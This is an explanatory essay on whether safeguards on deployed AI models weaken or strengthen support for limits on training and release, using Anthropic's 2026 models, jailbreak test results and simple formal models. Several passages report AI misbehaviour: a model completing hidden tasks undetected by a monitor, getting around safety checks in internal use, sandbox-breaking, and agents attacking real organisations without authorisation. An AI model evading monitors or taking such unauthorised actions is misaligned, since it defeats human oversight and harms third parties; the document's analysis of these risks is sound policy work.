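# Whether safeguards on deployed AI reduce support for limits on training and release

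## Safeguards, upstream limits and the two questions about them

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, can limit the harm from a model at different stages. Safeguards apply to models already in use and include software that blocks dangerous requests, staff who look for misuse, and rules about what customers may do. Upstream limits restrict which models a company may train, or whom it may give them to. Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have argued over how the two kinds of measure affect each other. Some fear that good safeguards on a finished model remove the reason, or the political will, to restrict the next one, while others expect safeguards to make later restrictions easier to introduce.

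A *downstream safeguard* is a measure that acts on a model in use, such as a filter on its inputs or outputs, monitoring, an account check or a usage policy. An *upstream limit* is a restriction on training or releasing a model, such as a pause, a licence, a required test before release or a ban on publishing the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run it.

### From training to daily use

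The Mythos models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, are a convenient example because they were subject to both kinds of measure within a few months in 2026.

Before a training run starts, a regulator knows little about it except its size. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore suggested using the amount of computation as a first way to identify models that need oversight, though they conceded that good data and new algorithms matter too. A compute threshold only determines which developers must report, run tests or apply for a licence.

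Limits can also apply directly to training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A less drastic proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow or what goes into developing them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Companies can also delay training voluntarily. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed such a delay.

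Anthropic added a check between training and internal use for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of its line. Early signs during training pointed to a very capable model, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving an early version to its staff on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Customer-facing filters could not have helped at this stage because customers were not yet using the model.

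In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic then kept it from the general public and offered it to a small number of partners, on terms that confined them to cybersecurity work. This is a staged release, in which a few users get a model before, or instead of, everyone else. It was voluntary, and Anthropic notes that even its own safety framework (its published policy tying capabilities to required safeguards) did not require it. A licence would also apply at the point of release, but the decision would no longer be the company's. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues describe, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

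Anthropic also keeps its models' weights private. This affects every later stage, because anyone who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's filters and monitoring.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders of software and infrastructure. The versions differ mostly in their filters. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and step in when a request or an answer looks dangerous. An older, weaker model then replies, which Anthropic said happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. For monitoring, Anthropic required user data to be kept for 30 days, which it said would help it detect new kinds of attack, according to iTnews'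 *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. By November, with version 5.2, organisations in cybersecurity and biology could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes, a form of account check.

### Borderline cases

Not everything sits neatly on one side. The most useful test is what a measure restricts, whoever orders it and whenever it arrives.

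Safety training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, takes place before release and yet counts as a downstream safeguard. It changes what users can get from the model and leaves the company free to train and release as it likes. Anthropic treats it the same way, as one layer of defence alongside the classifiers and the later analysis of misuse. It does differ from a filter in one respect: it is part of the weights and travels with them. That doesn't make it permanent. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that a developer who modifies someone else's model can override its training to refuse. (They use "upstream" and "downstream" for the firms that build models and the firms that adapt them, which is a different distinction.)

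A safeguard also stays downstream when the law requires it. California's AI Transparency Act, which *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives as an example of a law about the authenticity of content, requires developers to enable digital watermarks. A watermark acts on what a model produces in use, whether the company adds it voluntarily or to comply with a statute. The "kill switch" bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would require companies to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, and these would be downstream safeguards too. If a law forbids release until a model's safeguards pass a government test, the safeguards are still downstream, but the test is an upstream limit because it can keep the model off the market.

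A limit on release can come after the release itself. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, and because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. The order was a limit on release because it restricted who could have the model at all.

Legislators have also distinguished development from deployment. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would have overridden state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, while leaving states their authority over activity at or after deployment. Under such a law, a state could still require filters but would lose much of its power over training.

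### Need and support

People who ask whether safeguards "replace" upstream limits may be asking about risk or about politics.

The question about risk is whether safeguards make a limit less necessary. This is a matter of arithmetic and measurement, not opinion, and the answer depends on the danger. If the danger is a criminal typing requests into a company's service, a filter that catches nearly all of them reduces the need for a limit. If the danger is a model misbehaving inside the company, or other people having copies of the weights, the same filter doesn't change the need for a limit. Amodei divides the problem in roughly this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He ties the risk of misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and test, and the risk of losing control of a model to careful training, the ability to inspect the model, and whether developers are willing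 or required to hold it back.

The political question is whether safeguards make people less willing to back limits. *Crowding out* occurs when the presence or promise of one policy reduces support for another; *crowding in* occurs when it increases that support. The worry about crowding out already comes up in AI policy outside the debate about filters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI systems, addresses the objection, among others, that its proposal could crowd out advance regulation.

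Safeguards can affect the need for upstream limits and public support for them differently. Suppose a company advertises an excellent filter on its chatbot, but the main danger is theft of the weights. Voters who hear about the filter may worry less, though the need for a limit hasn't changed. Or suppose the filter does remove most of the danger, but the publicity around it frightens people who had never thought about AI and cyberattacks. Then support rises while need falls. Crowding out does harm when support falls further than need, but a fall in support isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who wanted a release ban because of one specific danger has good reason to want it less after learning that a filter has dealt with that danger.

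People can judge safeguards on present systems separately from limits on future ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, apart from economic and social effects. He also thinks that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry falls far short of what superintelligence would require. Much of the disagreement depends on whether most people separate the two judgements in this way, which is an empirical question.

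### Why support might fall, and why it might rise

The argument for crowding out is that safeguards reduce support for upstream limits by lowering perceived risk. People who see that a model has filters and that a company bans bad users may conclude that the danger is under control, and a pause or a licence then looks like a heavy burden for little gain. Some evidence links perceived risk to support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in which respondents chose between regulatory options, found that people who rated AI as more of a risk preferred safety over innovation by a much wider margin than people who rated the risk low. But respondents already held these views of the risk, so the comparison can't show that lowering a person's sense of risk would lower their demand for regulation. It also doesn't test whether safeguards lower the sense of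 risk.

Support for limits could also fall even if nobody's view of the danger changes, because a pause can look extreme next to a moderate option such as a filter.

The end of the export controls on Fable 5 could be a case of crowding out, but two other explanations fit about equally well. The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Government researchers tested the new safeguards and judged them extremely strong, so officials may have been responding sensibly to a lower risk. Anthropic also maintains that much weaker models could have found the same software flaws, in which case there was little need for the controls in the first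 place and lifting them corrected an error.

There are several independent arguments for crowding in. One is that safeguards draw public attention to the danger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had to explain why another model would answer some questions, and it said that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities could do serious damage. A blocked request also gives the user a smaller warning of the same kind.

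Safeguards may also show that restraint is feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, which pressures its rivals to do the same. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument about government in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that companies that adopt safety frameworks make effective regulation more likely, and added that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder. His support for the frameworks therefore rested partly on a political prediction that could prove wrong.

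A firm that pays for safeguards, and annoys its customers with false alarms, also has a self-interested reason to want its competitors under the same burden. In the post that announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" with rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. But such a firm may want to make compulsory what it already does. Many of the commitments in that post concern testing safeguards, sharing information about ways to get around them and grading such findings by severity. Early government access before release could become an upstream limit if Congress made it binding, but a common scale for grading findings could not. Amodei's call in September to slow the growth of capabilities went much further, but the first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which is not evidence that having safeguards changed his mind.

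### Whose support, and compared with what

Support means something different for each group. For the public it is mostly an opinion, formed from news and from people's own use of chatbots. Companies show it through their conduct and lobbying, and they know what a limit would cost them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that when the White House asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Legislators write and vote on bills, but they have little time and get much of their technical knowledge from advisers and from people who want something. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told senators, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that the companies' voluntary steps would keep falling short without binding federal standards.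 A senator who hears the opposite from a company may conclude that the voluntary steps are enough. Safeguards could easily reassure legislators and leave the public as worried as before, or persuade one company to favour limits while its competitors become more opposed to them.

For any of these groups, the claim that safeguards reduce support compares the world as it is with the same world without safeguards, and we can observe only the first. In a 2026 Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question was about regulation in general, but it can stand in here for support for limits. If the figure would have been 75 percent without filters and usage policies, safeguards have reduced support by ten points, though a solid majority remains. If it would have been 55 percent, they have increased support by ten points.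 We can't tell from the survey which is true. A rise in support over time is hardly more informative, because other events also affect opinion. For example, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, and that alone could have moved opinion, whatever effect filters had.

Whether the safeguards appear to have raised or lowered support for limits also depends on what would have happened without them. If Anthropic had been unable to build good filters for Fable 5, it might have kept the model from the public, as it did with Mythos Preview. Most people would then never have used so capable a model or heard why it needed filters, so compared with that outcome, the filters might appear to have raised support. Or Anthropic might have released the model with weak filters, and a wave of attacks might have followed, and then a surge in demand for limits.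 Compared with that outcome, the filters would probably appear to have lowered support.

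## How much of the work of upstream limits safeguards can do

Two measures are *substitutes in risk* if each removes less risk once the other is in place, and *complements in risk* if each removes more. Seat belts and speed limits are partly substitutes, because belts leave fewer deaths for a lower limit to prevent. A burglar alarm and a guard who answers it are complements, because neither does much alone. Filters on a chatbot can be substitutes for an upstream limit or complements to it, depending on the limit.

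### An invented example with three channels

Suppose a developer offers a powerful model through its own service and also publishes the weights of a smaller version. In this invented example, the two would cause 100 units of expected harm without any precautions, where expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The service accounts for 70 units, the published weights (known as *open weights*) for 20, and theft of the unpublished weights or use of the model inside the company for the remaining 10.

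The developer now adds filters that stop 95 percent of the harm on the service, leaving 3.5 units there. The filters don't affect the other channels, so the total is 3.5 + 20 + 10 = 33.5. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The filters have removed about two-thirds of the harm, and about nine-tenths of what is left comes through channels they don't cover.

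If a limit on training halved the harm in every channel, for instance by keeping the model less capable, it would prevent 50 units of harm without filters. With filters, it would prevent only 16.75 units, half of the remaining 33.5. The filters and the training limit are therefore substitutes, because each reduces the harm left for the other to prevent.

Closing the weights, by contrast, complements filters, because it prevents more harm when filters are in place. Suppose the developer stops publishing the weights, and everyone who would have misused the open copy turns to the service instead. Without filters, this prevents no harm, because the same people do the same harm through the service. With filters, 90 units of attempted harm reach the service and 4.5 get through, so total harm falls by 19 units, from 33.5 to 14.5.

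| | Harm without filters | Harm with filters |
|---|---|---|
| No upstream limit | 100 | 33.5 |
| Training limit that halves all harm | 50 | 16.75 |
| Weights closed, misusers move to the service | 100 | 14.5 |

Whether safeguards replace upstream limits depends on the limit. Some limits are just as useful with filters in place. For example, a required test before staff may use a new model addresses only the danger inside the company, so it would prevent the same amount of harm with or without filters.

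How much closing the weights reduces harm depends on where the misusers go. If they all give up, harm falls by 20 units whether or not the service has filters. If half of them give up and half move to the service, it falls by 10 units without filters and 19.5 with them. Let *w* be the harm through open weights, *m* the share of it that moves to the service, and *f* the share that the filters stop. Closing the weights reduces harm by *w*(1 − *m*) without filters and *w*(1 − *m*(1 − *f*)) with them. Filters therefore add *wmf* to the reduction. This is never negative, so in this set-up they can't make closing the weights less useful. If a training limit cuts all harm by a share *c*, filters shrink that reduction by *cfs*, where *s* is the harm through the service without filters. Better filters thus weaken the case for the training limit, but they strengthen the case for closing the weights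 if some misusers would move to the service.

The arithmetic holds the developer's conduct fixed, although good filters may also change what a company chooses to train and release.

### Expert opinion in 2024

In 2024, the figure of 95 percent would have come mostly from expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk, from attacks on critical infrastructure to discrimination, and 76 replied. Between 51 and 84 percent, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective. The range was 51 to 78 percent for red lines that an outside body sets and that force a company to halt development or deployment when a model crosses one. It was 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before deployment, though an audit is an upstream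 limit only if someone can use it to stop a release.

The respondents thus rated filters about as highly as a rule that could stop a model. But they rated each measure separately, so we can't tell from their answers how much such a rule would add once a company has filters. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions rule out many of the ways either kind of measure can fail. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. The survey is now mainly a record of what specialists believed when GPT-4o was current, shortly before Anthropic published results for its classifiers.

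### How filters perform on the developer's own service

Testers measure a filter by trying to get past it. A prompting method that succeeds is called a *jailbreak*, and a *universal jailbreak* works on most of the dangerous requests in a field, such as weapons. Developers also measure false refusals, harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake, and the extra computing power the filter uses.

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made far fewer mistakes in January 2026 than in January 2025. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a check requiring little compute on every exchange and passes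 only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute of a single-classifier design from earlier in the same project. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and none found a method that answered all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These results can't be converted into a figure like 95 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on an older design and two in 226,000 on its replacement, about half the rate. But an attacker who has found one weakness can use it until the developer fixes it, so harm may not fall in proportion to the rate. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort.

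Anthropic directly measured how often Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, responds harmlessly to harmful requests. It tested the model without its classifiers, using requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time without standing instructions and 99.53 percent of the time on the company's website, where it has them. It wrongly refused none of the harmless requests without standing instructions and 0.34 percent on the website. Each test was a single message, but a real person can try again after a refusal, so the share of requests a model refuses will usually be higher than the share of determined people it stops.

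Fable 5.1's cyberattack classifiers scored so well on Anthropic's own coverage test that the test can measure little further improvement. Three outside firms tested them harder. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, both on subjects that also have legitimate uses. All three firms worked with Anthropic, which published the results.

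The older Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers block. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and concluded that it gives the public no added help with them. A ban on releasing Fable 5.1 would still have left the public with Opus 4.8. For this danger on this service, the classifiers therefore provide nearly all the protection that a release ban could have, as long as they keep working.

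This protection inconveniences users because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, so that a small breach gives an attacker nothing of value. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the export controls, it added a classifier that flagged even more routine coding work. Later updates restricted fewer requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85 percent in biology questions passed to a weaker model. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocked requests can't confirm that, because a filter blocks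 less both when it makes fewer mistakes and when it misses more attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has had more success as an attacker. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the effort again. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

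Protection also varies widely between companies and subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available methods worked against some recent models, and that biology was much better defended than most other areas. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. Anthropic's figures therefore show what a company can achieve when it tries hard. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards.

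The 95 percent figure looks plausible, perhaps even low, for casual misuse of a well-defended service, but it is probably too high for experts with days to spend. If the filters in the example stopped only half the harm on the service, 65 units would remain. The training limit would then prevent 32.5 units instead of 16.75, and closing the weights would prevent 10 instead of 19.

### Open weights, theft and internal use

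In the example, even perfect filters would only reduce the total harm from 33.5 units to 30, since the rest never passes through the service.

On similar grounds, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that safeguards alone are not enough. Some developers will leave them out because they can make a product worse. The French company Mistral, for example, released some weights without safeguards so that users could test their own moderation. A country that requires safeguards can't impose them on developers in countries that don't. Small teams that have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and unpublished weights can leak or be stolen.

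Later measurements support what they said about open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. AISI put the lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or repair the model's safeguards. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

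Cheap open models could also undo some of the benefit of filters on the service, because people whom a filter blocks may switch to one. Suppose that half of the blocked harm in the example returns through open weights. The filters then remove 33.25 units instead of 66.5, and 66.75 remain. Closing the weights would prevent 52.25 units, much more than if blocked users did not switch, because it would also stop the harm that returns through open models. This assumes that the open model is good enough for these users' purposes, which is less likely for the newest capabilities than for older ones.

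Developers can build some protection into a model's weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without much damage to their other abilities, but that it might not last if someone trained the models further.

There is much less evidence on theft. Bernardi and colleagues could cite the leak of Meta's Llama model, which appeared online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Filters don't stop a thief, and a limit on release doesn't help much either, because an unreleased model can still be stolen from the company's servers. The measures that help are better security and not training the model at all. Experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues gave advanced information security mixed ratings.

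The main safeguard for internal use is monitoring what the model does. Anthropic tests this by having a model attempt a hidden task while another model watches. Mythos 5.1 completed the hidden task undetected in 22 percent of attempts when it worked without reasoning first, and in 13.9 percent when it reasoned. These tests show what the model can do on request, not what it does unprompted. In Anthropic's actual internal use, monitoring caught the model getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs examined, apparently to finish a user's task. The tests suggest that monitoring could miss some cases, which this figure would not include.

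A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, meaning one through software or suppliers that the target relies on. This happened in a government laboratory, but developers' staff also work with versions of models that lack the public filters. A limit on public release wouldn't prevent such an incident, but a limit on training could, as could a required test before anyone gives the model tools and network access.

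### Upstream limits leak too

Bernardi and colleagues group upstream limits and filters together, as attempts to control which capabilities exist and who has them, and expect both to weaken as training gets cheaper. Their argument therefore does not favour upstream limits over filters. OpenAI spent at least an estimated $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A limit set at a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover small firms, and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues think is neither practical nor desirable. They propose adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the damage from a given capability, such as training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

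The Llama leak is also evidence against limits on release, because Meta had restricted access to the model and the restriction failed within a week.

Foreign developers are a larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI rated the model's overall abilities about level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. A purely American limit on training would not bind Z.ai.

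This gap weakens the case for a training limit more when filters are already in place. Suppose the open weights in the example come from a foreign developer beyond the law's reach, so the training limit halves only the other 80 units. Without filters, the limit then removes 40 units of risk instead of 50, a loss of one-fifth. With filters, it removes 6.75 instead of 16.75, a loss of three-fifths, because most of the remaining risk comes through open weights. An international agreement that covered the foreign developer would recover those 10 units, but even a complete domestic ban would not affect the foreign model.

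The loss may be smaller if foreign developers depend on American models. Help Net Security mentions Anthropic's efforts against illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. To the extent that competitors advance this way, holding back an American model would slow them too.

Even an imperfect measure can delay misuse. AISI argues that nobody can ensure every model with a dangerous capability is well defended, but that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay attackers from getting easy access to it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. A training limit that slows every developer would give them longer. A limit that slows only the leaders might not, because defenders now get early access to the strongest closed models and can fix weaknesses before open models catch up. If the leaders paused and the followers didn't, attackers could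 get the capability at about the same time as they would have without the pause, and defenders would have had less time to work with it first.

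## What formal models predict

Calculations of residual risk don't account for how people react to safeguards. Voters who hear about a new filter may change their minds about a pause, and a company that has a filter may train a model it otherwise wouldn't have. Formal models derive what people would do from assumptions about what they want and believe. These models can show which facts determine whether safeguards weaken or strengthen support for limits, but they can't show how people actually behave.

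### One citizen and one limit

Suppose a citizen is deciding whether to back an upstream limit. (This model is only an illustration.) She perceives a risk *R*, thinks that safeguards remove a share *s* of it, and thinks that the limit would remove a share *u* of the rest. The limit would also cost her something, *c*, perhaps in dearer services or slower medical research. She backs it if

*u*(1 − *s*)*R* > *c*.

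If *R* is 10, *u* is 0.5 and *c* is 3, the limit is worth 5 to her without safeguards, and she backs it. A company then announces filters that she believes halve the risk. The limit is now worth 2.5 to her, which is less than *c*, so she stops backing it, an effect called crowding out.

The announcement may also alarm her. If it teaches her that chatbots can help hackers, and *R* rises to 15, the limit is worth 3.75. She still backs it, though by a smaller margin than before. Only if *R* rises above 20 is the limit worth more to her than the original 5. In general, if *R*′ is her new sense of the risk, safeguards make the limit more valuable when *u*(1 − *s*)*R*′ is greater than *uR*, which means

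*R*′ > *R*/(1 − *s*).

This is the condition for crowding in. It doesn't depend on the cost of the limit or, as long as the limit's effectiveness stays constant, on how effective it is.

The increase in alarm needed to crowd in support for limits grows steeply with a person's trust in the safeguards. If she thinks they remove a tenth of the risk, her sense of the danger has to rise by about 11 percent. If she thinks they remove 95 percent, it has to rise twentyfold. A company that persuades people its filters are nearly perfect will therefore almost never crowd in support, however frightening its explanation of why they were needed, but one that describes the danger vividly and is modest about its filters might do so.

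Worry and support can also move in opposite directions. Suppose people differ only in how much they would lose under the limit, and these losses are spread evenly between 0 and 10. At first, half the population backs the limit. An announcement then raises everyone's *R* from 10 to 15 and convinces them that filters halve the risk, and support falls to 37.5 percent. Polls would show a large increase in worry and a 12.5-point drop in support for the limit.

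So far *u* has stayed fixed, but for some limits it should change when filters are added. In the earlier example with three channels, closing the weights prevented no harm without filters, but with filters it prevented 19 of the remaining 33.5 units, if all the misusers moved to the service. For a citizen who understands this, *u* rises from 0 to about 0.57, and the filters make closing the weights attractive without alarming her. A citizen who thinks of "AI risk" as one quantity will miss this and apply *s* to everything, including dangers that the filters don't reduce.

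Safeguards might also lower *c*. If they convince her that companies can be careful and still make useful products, and *c* falls from 3 to 2, she continues to support a limit worth only 2.5.

A *menu effect* is a change in what people choose because a new option is available, while their view of the old options stays the same. Let *c* be 2, and suppose that the filters reduce her benefit by 1 through refused requests and higher prices. The limit alone gives her a net gain of 3, the filters alone give 4, and both together give 4.5. She wants both, but if a survey lets her pick only one, she will pick the filters, and it will look as if the filters had reduced her support for the limit.

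### A safety floor that lowers safety

Rules about products can also change what the makers of the underlying models do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a *generalist*, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Customers pay according to the final product. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

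A floor for the specialist resembles a legal requirement to put safeguards on products, while a floor for the generalist resembles an upstream limit, provided that the law bars models below the floor from the market.

In the simplest version, only safety affects the firms' costs and revenue. Let *x* be the safety level the generalist reaches and *y* the final safety level. The generalist's profit is δ*ry* − *ax*², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)*ry* − *b*(*y* − *x*)². The revenue per unit of safety is *r*, the generalist's share of it is δ, and *a* and *b* set how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

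With an even split, *r* equal to 4 and both cost parameters equal to 1, the generalist earns 2*y* − *x*² and the specialist earns 2*y* − (*y* − *x*)². The specialist moves last. It earns 2 for each unit of safety it adds, and its marginal cost reaches 2 when it has added one unit, so it stops at *y* = *x* + 1. The generalist can foresee this, so its payoff is 2(*x* + 1) − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 1. Without regulation, final safety is therefore 2 and each firm earns 3.

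Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the specialist alone. The generalist would earn 3 if it invested as before, but it earns 3.2 by investing nothing, because the specialist still has to reach 1.6 and the generalist still collects half the revenue. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.64, which is still better than walking away, so it does all the work and stops at the floor. The rule therefore lowers final safety from 2 to 1.6.

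A very weak floor does not lower safety. With a floor of 1.4, the generalist would earn only 2.8 by investing nothing, so it keeps investing and final safety stays at 2. Floors between 1.5 and 2 lower final safety, while floors above 2 raise it but leave the specialist worse off.

| Floors | Level the generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
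| Specialist 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Generalist 1.2, specialist 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Generalist 1.1, specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Generalist 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding a floor of 1.2 for the generalist reverses the loss of safety. The generalist can no longer leave everything to the specialist, and the specialist still adds its usual one unit, so final safety is 2.2. The generalist's floor alone produces this result, since the specialist ends up well above 1.6 anyway.

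With floors of 1.1 and 2.2, both firms earn more than they would without any law. They can't achieve this by agreement, because once the generalist has reached 1.1, the specialist earns slightly more by stopping at 2.1 (3.2 instead of 3.19). The generalist would then earn 2.99, less than it started with, so it won't move to 1.1 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device in such cases, and suggest that this is one reason firms ask to be regulated. A company could therefore favour limits on itself without wanting to burden its rivals. But in this example the generalist would gain more from a strict floor for the specialist alone.

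That last result depends on the fixed split, since a specialist left with nothing would demand a larger share. Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split and find that floors can still backfire under several bargaining rules. They also prove that, in any game of this simple kind, some floor just under the unregulated level backfires whenever each firm gets part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the specialist gets most of the revenue. They also simulate 49,686 games in which firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and again find floors that backfire.

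The theorem doesn't apply to a company that both trains a model and runs the service. With the same numbers, such a company would choose a safety level of 4 and earn 8, and a floor below 4 wouldn't change its choice. The result therefore covers the many firms that build products on other companies' models, but not Anthropic's filters on its own chatbot. The theorem also requires that customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for it, neither firm invests in safety without regulation, and any floor that leaves the firms in business raises safety.

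Laufer and colleagues model investment but leave out voters and political support. Voters could make the problem worse if they mistook the floor of 1.6 for an improvement, because support for a limit on the generalist would then fall just as the need for one rose.

### Restraint that heads off a law

In the first model, the citizen reacts to safeguards that a company has already chosen, but a company that can predict her reaction may take it into account when choosing them. *Forestalling* is voluntary self-restraint by firms that prevents stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution. Organising and lobbying for a law is costly, so consumers do it only if the law would reduce pollution enough to be worth it. Firms can prevent the campaign by reducing pollution themselves. Maxwell and colleagues compare this with a business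 that keeps a competitor out of its market. The business normally does so by making entry less attractive, for example by building spare capacity for a price war, whereas the polluter deters lobbying by making consumers better off.

In the citizen model, a company would choose the smallest *s* at which the citizen no longer backs the limit, which is 1 − *c*/(*uR*). If *c* includes the effort of campaigning, and *R* stays at 10, *u* at 0.5 and *c* at 3, this value is 0.4. If the citizen perceived a risk of 20, the company would have to remove 70 percent of it. Greater public fear therefore leads to better safeguards but still no law. The company will do this only if the safeguards cost it less than the limit would.

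She may well be better off as a result. With the limit alone, she would lose 5 units to harm and 3 to the limit, 8 in total. With safeguards that remove 40 percent of the risk, she loses 6 to harm and nothing to the limit. The company also saves money, and nobody has deceived anyone.

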